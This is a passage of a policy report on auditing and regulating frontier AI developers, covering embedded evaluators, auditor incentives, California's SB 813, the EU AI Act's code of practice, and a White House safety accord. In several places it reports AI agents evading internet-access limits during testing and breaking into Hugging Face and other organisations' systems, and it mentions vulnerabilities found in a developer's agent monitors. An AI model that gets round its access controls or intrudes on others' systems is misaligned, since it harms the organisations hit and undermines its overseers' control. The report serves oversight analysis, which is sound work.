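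Anthropic's eight claims are structured, but they use phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" and "likely to be mitigated". Nobody can measure how unlikely a hidden misalignment is the way a financial auditor can count the money in a bank account, and two competent reviewers could read the same evidence and disagree. METR encountered this difficulty in its November assessment, where much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

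Cotra's objection is strongest for broad judgements about risk like this one. If only a handful of people can see the evidence, other researchers cannot correct their reasoning or use the evidence to develop better methods. The objection is weaker for narrow factual claims, because an auditor can check whether a company ran a test on the day it said it did, or whether its monitors were switched on, without a mature science of AI risk. A sensible programme might therefore start with factual claims, and ask companies to publish as much as they can of the evidence behind their broader judgements.

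### Evaluators inside the company

Some dangers are hard to examine from outside a company. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face by getting around limits on their internet access during internal testing. An evaluator who had tested only the finished product would have learned little about the controls that failed.

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research centre GovAI, recommend "embedded assessments". Evaluators would typically work in the developer's offices, with the kind of access to systems, staff and documents that employees doing similar work have. Nuclear power, banking and food production already have on-site inspections of this sort.

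METR carried out the first independent audit of a frontier AI developer in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This suggests that an outsider could find problems that Anthropic's staff had missed.

The second took place at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. Evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on site but could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to delegate a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

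Both visits were short and narrow. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessments instead, covering at least how a company monitors its agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models are aligned. The company would have to give the evaluators a specific reason for refusing any request for information. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and the company could redact sensitive information but not findings that were merely unflattering.

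Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Amodei promised an ongoing arrangement and compared it to regulators placing supervisors inside banks.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison between METR and a bank supervisor, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff for the job and is too close to the people it would be checking. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

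Gyges is right that METR has no authority over Anthropic, but concluding that METR cannot be a meaningful check goes too far. METR found real vulnerabilities in March and published criticism in October that was presumably unwelcome to Anthropic. However, METR has been useful while Anthropic wanted its help, and nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded evaluator finds a problem that would cost the company billions of dollars to fix.

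### Who pays the auditor?

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, Scripps News reports. But at a California Senate hearing in October 2026, METR staff member Rif Saurous said auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies would keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

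A commercial auditor has more to lose from a harsh report. Suppose a developer pays an audit firm $2 million a year, whatever the firm finds. If a harsh report lowers the firm's chance of getting next year's contract from 90 to 50 per cent, writing one costs it an expected $800,000. The firm therefore has a reason to soften its findings even if no one offers a bribe or mentions the next contract.

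The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who reported to the state's environmental regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They left about half of the plants under the old system and made four changes for the rest:

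- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors got a fixed fee from a central pool, not from the plant.
- Independent technicians went back to a random selection of plants and measured the pollution again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The technicians found that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit, which is hard to explain by faulty equipment.

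The new rules made auditors 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. So the old system failed in Gujarat at least partly because of the incentives it gave auditors.

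The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show precisely how much each one contributed. AI developers also differ from factories. A technician can check an auditor's reading by measuring a chimney's emissions again. Someone could likewise rerun an AI evaluation or draw a new sample of logs, but no second measurement would settle whether Anthropic's overall risk was low. Random assignment also requires enough competent auditors, and few organisations can yet assess a frontier developer. The regulator in Gujarat could order a plant to close, which gave plants a reason to care about an honest report.

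Brundage and colleagues suggest several protections, including compulsory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between AI companies and auditors, and standard terms to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also want a body, modelled on the one that oversees US accounting firms, that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. They say new ways of paying auditors should be explored urgently, but do not settle on one.

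### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

California has gone further than most governments in regulating AI auditors themselves. Before SB 813 became law in September 2026, legislators dropped the 2025 draft's presumption of reasonable care and a later proposal for a California AI Standards and Safety Commission to choose the assessors. The enacted text gives that work to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, although the GovBuddy summary printed above the text still describes the commission.

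An auditor that applies to become an independent verification organisation (IVO) proposes its own tests, metrics and methods. But by law, the agency must also convene working groups on standards that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, which gives the industry a say in the standards without giving it control over them.

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's experiment | SB 813 |
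|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer, if it wants an audit |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | The developer may pay, at reasonable market rates |
| Can pay depend on the result? | The plant could drop an auditor it disliked | Only on accuracy, in the second year | No, but the developer can hire someone else next time |
| Does anyone repeat the auditor's work? | Not routinely | Yes, at random | The law does not require it |

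On these points SB 813 is closer to the system that failed. Its ban on payment by results would not remove the $800,000 incentive in the earlier example, because the fee in that example was fixed. The agency must, however, develop procedures for suspending or dropping an IVO for conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports or poor record-keeping. Random checks would be a cheap way to apply the lesson from Gujarat, and the agency could add them when it writes its criteria.

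The law also does not require an IVO to publish what it finds at any particular developer. The IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any funding changes that bear on its independence.

Under the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive in a suit over harm, so it could help either side. A careful developer could point to the audit, and a plaintiff would presumably want the jury to hear the auditor's warnings.

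AB 1405 covers the second of the three jobs, checking compliance with state law. The governor's office describes it as creating a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Auditors must register to do that work, whereas designation under SB 813 is more like an optional certificate of expertise in risk. The boundary is slightly unclear because SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of compliance auditor but lets it register without carrying out compliance audits.

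Nine days after signing SB 813, Governor Gavin Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to set the application requirements, procedures and criteria for IVOs, eight months earlier than the statute does. The order also sets a deadline of 1 December 2027 for work that it identifies only by a section of the Government Code. This work is the registry of auditors, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The order does not mention the ban on unregistered auditors, which presumably still begins in January 2029.

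Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on stronger laws, including whether large developers should have to host IVOs in their offices and whether an IVO should verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies file. The agency's report is dated 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and Newsom released it two days later.

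The recommendations summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would make SB 813's optional audit compulsory. The state would set baseline standards, and independent organisations would test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would also have to show that they could shut a model down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency.

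Two of the proposals address weaknesses that METR's work and the Gujarat experiment exposed. UA.News reports that auditors would give state regulators their unredacted findings, so a company could keep its secrets from competitors while still disclosing them to the government. According to CalMatters, the report recommends only that California consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that developers would no longer choose their own. The proposals bind no one unless the legislature acts, and its members could not introduce new bills until 7 December.

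## How does co-regulation work when a statute stands behind it?

The European Union passed a law on advanced AI, then had outside experts write a voluntary code on how to comply with it. A developer that refuses to sign the code still has to obey the law. The United States has no such federal law, but at least three proposals there would combine private rule-writing with government authority.

### What the AI Act leaves to the code

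The AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task. Developers of models trained with at least 10²³ operations must document them and have a copyright policy. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations also have the four heavier duties on evaluation, risk, incidents and security. CSIS points out that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, can place a smaller model in the upper tier if the model seems dangerous enough. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building an upper-tier model.

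The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed, including academics, developers, civil society groups and representatives of EU governments, according to Technology's Legal Edge. The experts were under pressure because the Act allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if they did not produce an adequate code by August 2025. They published the code that July, two months behind schedule but before the August deadline.

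The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is relevant only to the few companies with upper-tier models. A signatory must write a safety framework, similar to the one California's SB 53 requires, and normally has to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks before releasing it. The company sets its own limits on acceptable risk but must justify them to a regulator.

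CSIS compared the chapter with American state bills and found that it covers more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A developer has two days to report an incident that badly disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a major cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to people's health, rights or property, or to the environment.

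The most disputed part of the chapter was outside evaluation. The Act lets a developer evaluate its own model, but the code calls for an outside evaluator unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified one. Companies objected that this went beyond the Act, and Bengio replied that they should not "grade their own homework".

The companies had a point about the law, because a code that merely explains a statute should not add duties to it. But the second exception is already broad. So few organisations can assess a frontier model that a developer might often be able to say truthfully that it could not find one.

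### Who signed, and what did they gain?

A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other companies get. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. The Commission can still fine a signatory, but it must take commitments made under the code into account when it sets the fine.

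A company that stays out has to show compliance by other means. It can expect more requests for information and will have to answer them in more detail, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed despite saying that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that other parts of the rules would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions were an overreach.

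Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either.

Meta refused to sign the code, but it must still meet all of the Act's duties. Its refusal leaves it free to argue that the Act requires less than the code does, which would help Meta if a court agreed. Until then, Meta has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough, without being able to rely on the code, which the Commission has already endorsed.

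### Has the EU used its powers?

The duties on developers began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model (if necessary with access to the source code), and require a developer to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can restrict a model or take it off the market. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts that maximum at more than €9 billion.

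Before August, the European Commission held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. Its publication *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these as its first tool of choice. The Commission's stronger powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests asked about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the dialogues.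 The Commission has not published a list of recipients, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is treating non-signatories more strictly, as it said it would.

The hardest test so far came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing and Anthropic's Claude broke into the systems of three organisations during security tests, after a testing partner mistakenly gave it real internet access. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Australia waited about three months to hear that OpenAI's models had got into its government websites. The incidents were different, but a legal duty to report and an established contact in Brussels may well have helped the Commission hear sooner.

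OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents that did not satisfy it, and it then sent them formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. The Commission later also asked how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had caused harm and what the companies had changed since, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

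By early December, the Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI but had not opened them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that it might open them in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined anyone under these powers.

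The Commission might also lose a case about these incidents. The Act exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. But it also requires developers of upper-tier models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them, as well as of selling them. If the exemption applies, the EU could have little power over some of a developer's most dangerous activities, because they would happen before release.

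### What did the 2026 amendments change?

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July. It allows the AI Office to inspect a company's premises in the EU, make a company's promises legally binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. These powers strengthen enforcement, as news summaries such as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* report, but they cover only AI systems and not the underlying models.

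For example, ChatGPT is a system, and GPT, which generates its answers, is a model. The new powers would let inspectors visit OpenAI's European offices over a suspected breach of the rules on ChatGPT as a product, but not over a suspected failure to assess the model's ability to hack. For that, the Commission has to use its older powers, though these already let it evaluate the model and make some promises binding.

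The amendments also gave the Commission the job of deciding whether a code covers the Act's duties, although it must take "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion. The AI Office used to share this job with the board, which represents EU governments. The amendments also removed the Commission's option to approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU. That approval might have made the code harder for a company like Meta to ignore.

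### Three American designs

Google proposed a lighter scheme for the United States in June 2026. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, calls for an independent organisation, backed by industry and overseen by the federal government, to set safety standards for frontier models and verify independent audits. Audits would be voluntary, and Walker's summary mentions no penalty for skipping one. Because Google could still choose whether to follow the organisation's standards, the proposal is closer to California's optional audits than to the EU's system.

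In a proposal published by Lawfare, Thomas wants Congress to require any developer above set thresholds for computing power, revenue or research spending to join a self-regulatory organisation modelled on FINRA. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing association, would take on this role. Each member would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors approved by a new federal agency.

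A member company whose model scored above the limit on the forum's test for biological risk would have to run further tests and submit the results before releasing the model. If it released the model anyway, the forum could suspend the model and fine the company. If the forum did nothing, the agency could go to court itself. Small changes to a test could take effect at once, so the rules might keep up with the technology better than a statute could.

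The agency would have the final say on rules and penalties, partly because American courts hold it unconstitutional for Congress to give government power to a private body without public supervision. Thomas also expects the law to protect members from antitrust suits when they agree on safety standards, a protection companies cannot count on today.

The third design, regulatory markets, comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the government's targets, and could lose their licences if they failed.

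| | EU code | Google's proposal | Self-regulatory organisation | Regulatory markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detailed rules? | Independent experts, though developers set their own risk limits | The industry-backed body | The Frontier Model Forum | Competing private regulators |
| Who may reject them? | The Commission | Federal overseers, presumably | A new federal agency | The government, by refusing or revoking a licence |
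| Is joining compulsory? | No, but obeying the Act is | No | Yes, above set thresholds | Yes, but developers choose their regulator |
| Who pays? | Developers pay to comply; the EU pays for the AI Office | Industry, at least partly | Members, through fees | Developers |
| What follows a breach? | Orders, fines or removal of the model, if the company broke the Act | No stated penalty | Fines, suspension of the model or a ban on the company | Penalties from the private regulator, which may itself lose its licence |

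### Do these schemes join industry knowledge to public authority?

Supporters of co-regulation argue that a good scheme should combine companies' knowledge of how their models work with governments' power to enforce rules. The EU's experience gives this argument some early support. When the AI Office found the companies' voluntary documents inadequate, it could demand more and threaten a fine, which the British institute cannot do.

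But the EU's ability to check information has not kept pace with how much it collects. In an open letter described by Uuk, several campaign groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties still rely on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results itself. Christoph cites a recommendation that the team supervising general-purpose models grow to at least 160 people by 2030.

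#### Capture

A private regulator may come to serve the companies it is supposed to regulate. This is a serious risk in Thomas's design because members would sit on the board and lend staff to the committees that write audit rules. Thomas replies that companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process with public comment would at least be visible.

The board's composition would matter a great deal. FINRA's board must have a majority of independent directors. If a dozen AI developers each had a seat on the forum's board, it would need 13 independent directors for a majority, and Thomas does not say that independent directors must hold one. Compulsory membership would stop a careless company from undercutting the others, but the companies could still agree on a low standard that suited them all. Only the agency could prevent that, and it would depend on the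 same companies for much of its information.

The EU handles this problem better because the people who wrote its rules did not work for the developers. Companies still lobbied them, which may partly explain the exceptions to outside evaluation. How well Google's proposal handles the problem depends on how independent the body's leaders would be from the companies backing it. Regulatory markets spread the risk across several private regulators, so the capture of one would not compromise the whole system, though each might need to keep its biggest client happy.

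#### Competition among lenient verifiers

Regulatory markets are the most vulnerable to developers shopping for a lenient regulator. Suppose a strict regulator takes three months to approve a model, a lenient one takes two weeks, and each month of delay costs the developer $100 million. Choosing the lenient regulator saves about $250 million, probably much more than either regulator's fee, so the strict one would soon have few clients.

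Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would revoke the lenient regulator's licence if its clients missed the required outcomes. That could work for frequent harms such as minor accidents, but not for rare catastrophes. The government might allow each developer a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster a year, while a lenient regulator's four clients each run a 1-in-100 chance. There would still be an 82 per cent chance that none of them has a disaster in five years, in which case the government would see a clean record and renew the licence.

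The government could test the models itself instead of waiting for a disaster. Thomas objects that this would duplicate the private regulators' work, and prefers to have one organisation do the audits or set procedures that are easier to check. This objection is a little too strong, because the government could repeat a random sample of the tests, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings. But it would still need its own experts, which the scheme was partly meant to avoid.

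Thomas also describes a variant, "private governance", in which developers join a certified private body in return for protection from lawsuits. If one member's failure causes the body to lose its certification, every member loses that protection, so members have a reason to keep out careless companies. This works badly for a body with only one or two members, since there is hardly anyone to put pressure on a careless company.

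When there is only one self-regulatory organisation, members cannot leave for a more lenient one. Under Google's plan, one body would check all the auditors, but a developer that disliked strict auditors could go without an audit. In the EU, developers may look for a lenient outside evaluator, but the AI Office can appoint its own experts to examine the model again.

#### A regulator too weak to act

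Revoking a private regulator's licence may be too drastic to be a believable threat. Suppose three private regulators each oversee four developers. If the government revokes one licence, four developers have no regulator. They must stop releasing models until the other two regulators can take them on, or the government must let them continue unsupervised. Officials might well decide to overlook the regulator's failings instead. Smaller penalties would help, such as fining the regulator or barring it from taking new clients.

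The EU already has penalties ranging from a request for documents to the removal of a model, but it may lack the political will to use them against American companies. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

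Thomas's agency would have to supervise about a dozen very influential companies in its own country, though it would not face a foreign government. Thomas acknowledges that the agency would need to be willing to intervene. Fees would give the Frontier Model Forum a secure income, but the proposal does not explain how to protect the agency's budget from a Congress that those companies lobby. Overseers would need the least courage under Google's design because audits are voluntary, so a developer that expected to fail one could decline it without breaking any rule.

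## Why do some governments choose voluntary schemes and others legislate?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page safety accord at the White House. Earlier that day, a Republican senator had blocked a bill that would have created a federal board to set binding standards for AI developers. The EU, South Korea and China already had binding rules. Britain had no AI statute, and Japan had one without penalties.

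### The text of the accord

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had joined the 2023 White House commitments.

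Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which describes four layers of "controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. The controls cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways.
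2. **An internal checking team.** Its members make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This independent party assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer is broader than many earlier promises because it applies before release, which is when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The third layer is narrower than it looks because it calls for a review of compliance, not of whether the controls are strong enough.

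The companies write that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt these layers, and critics are right that this wording is hard to enforce. But the companies end with a firmer statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires the controls and audits. In a deception case, a regulator would quote that statement and the company's lawyers the earlier wording.

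In the sentence just before it, the signatories allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps", but they name no date or event, such as a failed audit, that would lead them to support a law.

The accord also sets no auditor qualifications, independence test, testing method or duty to publish results, according to the National Law Review. No federal agency supervises compliance, and the text does not specify what the board committee must do about a serious problem. Sanger reported that the companies had also committed to embedding outside experts, but this is not part of the four layers; Anthropic and OpenAI promised it separately.

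Two months later, on 3 December, the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to the first deadlines. They would set up their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

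These dates make the accord easier to check, since a company either has an auditor on 1 January or does not. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet its December deadline just by signing a contract.

### Why the White House chose an accord

The Trump administration opposed AI regulation from the start. Its supporters in Congress tried to override state AI laws but failed because members of both parties defended the states. In December 2025, Trump instead ordered federal agencies to sue states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026).

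That position briefly weakened in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software flaws by itself. CSIS reports that the White House then considered government review before release. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, talked about releasing models only after they had been "proven safe". By June, the proposed review had become voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409.

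Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other organisations' systems. By mid-September, Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman were all calling for more government oversight, while Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026). Trump signed the accord about two weeks later.

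The midterm elections probably influenced Trump's choice of an accord over legislation. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI. She describes the accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules. It let Trump respond to voters' fears before November without asking Congress to act.

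Republican leaders also argued that regulation would help China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China", according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. After the White House meeting, he promised further deliberation but not a bill.

The bill that failed that day came from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat. It would have required developers to give a new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department access to new models at least 45 days before release, and to report safety incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if national security was under imminent threat. Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz thought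 the bill gave the board and the department too much power, and wanted any federal standards to address state laws too. He said he was working with senators from both parties on a different bill about catastrophic risk.

This history only partly fits the theory that industries regulate themselves to avoid legislation. Several signatories were publicly asking for rules, which the president was resisting. The accord may still have made a law less likely, but here the government had as much reason as the industry to want that.

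### Supporters and critics

Supporters see the accord as a quick way to get safeguards that might otherwise take years. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had previously dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", but Sanger reports that he called the accord "far better than waiting years" for an international agreement that would probably never come. He has a point about speed. When China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington the week before, the only concrete result on AI was a plan for experts from the two countries to start talking.

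Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also calls it "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves other questions unanswered. The National Law Review makes a better case for the design. Banks and public companies already combine internal controls, outside tests and board oversight, and a rule requiring that structure may stay useful longer than one specifying how to build a model. But this is mainly an argument for the accord's four layers, which Congress could require by law.

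Critics doubt that the companies will restrain themselves when doing so costs them money. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching some of the largest stock market launches in history would put safety above their share price. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments and has consulted for Anthropic, thinks the government will have to act again.

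Even the signatories disagreed about what they had signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks was satisfied with the accord, while Amodei called it only "a start".

The accord will change more for some companies than for others. Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to independent evaluators, so hiring an auditor adds little to their promises. Perhaps the accord's most useful feature is that it requires more of signatories that had made no such commitment. But companies that haven't signed, including every Chinese developer, can ignore it.

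### What five other governments chose

In **the European Union**, the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to protect health, safety and fundamental rights and to prevent member states from passing conflicting rules. After ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, legislators added duties for general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper for "mandatory self-regulation" of these models through codes of conduct, but the final Act included binding duties.

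Britain has relied on voluntary testing. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, and a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In a November speech, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. He wants countries to agree on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks when Britain leads the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027.

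**Japan** passed an AI law in May 2025 that works much like a voluntary scheme. Companies must cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harms and offer guidance, but the law has no penalties. The government justified the law by pointing out that Japan lagged behind in developing and using AI, and that many Japanese people were anxious about the technology.

**South Korea** chose a binding law with small penalties. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and imposes safety duties on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Act's stated aims are to protect people's rights and dignity and to make the country more competitive.

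**China** regulates mainly through ministries. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. The rules aim to protect national security and the public interest while encouraging the technology. China has no comprehensive AI law, but its economic planning agency said in November 2026 that it would speed up legislation, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

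### Testing five explanations

The first four explanations in the table are reasons a government might prefer voluntary schemes or weak laws, and the fifth is a reason to legislate. A case fits if the government chose what the explanation predicts. The table leaves out cases where the evidence is unclear.

| Explanation | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative deadlock prevents a law | United States, EU, South Korea | Britain, Japan |
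| A government protects its own AI companies | United States, partly the EU | Britain, South Korea, China |
| A government lacks the expertise to regulate | Partly the United States | EU, Britain |
| A government fears falling behind | United States, Japan | China, partly South Korea |
| Public alarm produces a law | Partly the EU | United States, Japan |

#### Legislative deadlock

Deadlock is a large part of why Congress has not passed an AI safety law. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported in June 2026 that some Republicans did not want to give AI companies anything resembling a win, while many Democrats preferred to wait until after the midterms. The dispute over state laws makes agreement harder, because a federal safety bill can lose supporters whether it overrides those laws or leaves them alone.

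But deadlock was not the only obstacle in Congress. The president and the Speaker opposed acting quickly, and a blocked unanimous consent request shows only that at least one senator objected. Deadlock also cannot explain Britain, where a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass its bills, or Japan, whose parliament passed a law without penalties. The EU legislated even though its laws need the agreement of both the European Parliament and a large majority of national governments.

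#### Home companies to protect

Governments may be less willing to legislate when leading AI developers are based in their own countries. The United States has most of these developers and no federal law regulating them, while the EU has few and regulates mainly foreign companies. Within Europe, France, home of Mistral, and Germany, home of Aleph Alpha, wanted softer rules.

China has many leading developers and binding rules, which makes it the clearest counterexample to the idea that governments choose voluntary schemes to protect domestic developers. South Korea also legislated despite having developers to protect, though its small fines may reflect a wish to protect them. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its American owner would bear much of the cost of a British law, so if the idea were right, Britain should have been readier to legislate than it was. California passed SB 53 even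 though Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there.

#### Regulatory capacity

A government without experts might leave safety to companies because it cannot judge their work. The small size of America's testing centre supports this explanation, but the National Security Agency's expertise in hacking is evidence against it.

Britain and the EU did the opposite of what the limited-capacity explanation predicts. Britain built one of the strongest public testing bodies in the world and gave it no legal powers. The EU passed a law first and is still trying to hire enough people to enforce it. Limited capacity may better explain why even governments that legislate leave so much detail to companies and outside experts.

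#### Fear of falling behind

Both American and Japanese leaders have given this reason, which is some evidence for it. But Trump boasted that America was ahead of China and wanted to keep it that way, while Japan's government worried that the country was already behind. If leading and lagging both count as reasons to avoid regulation, the explanation can fit almost any country.

Fear of falling behind in AI does not determine how strict a country's rules will be. China wants to catch up with the United States but still requires companies to undergo security assessments before offering some services. South Korea put industry promotion and safety duties in the same Act. Such fear may lead governments to set smaller penalties without stopping them from legislating.

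#### Public alarm

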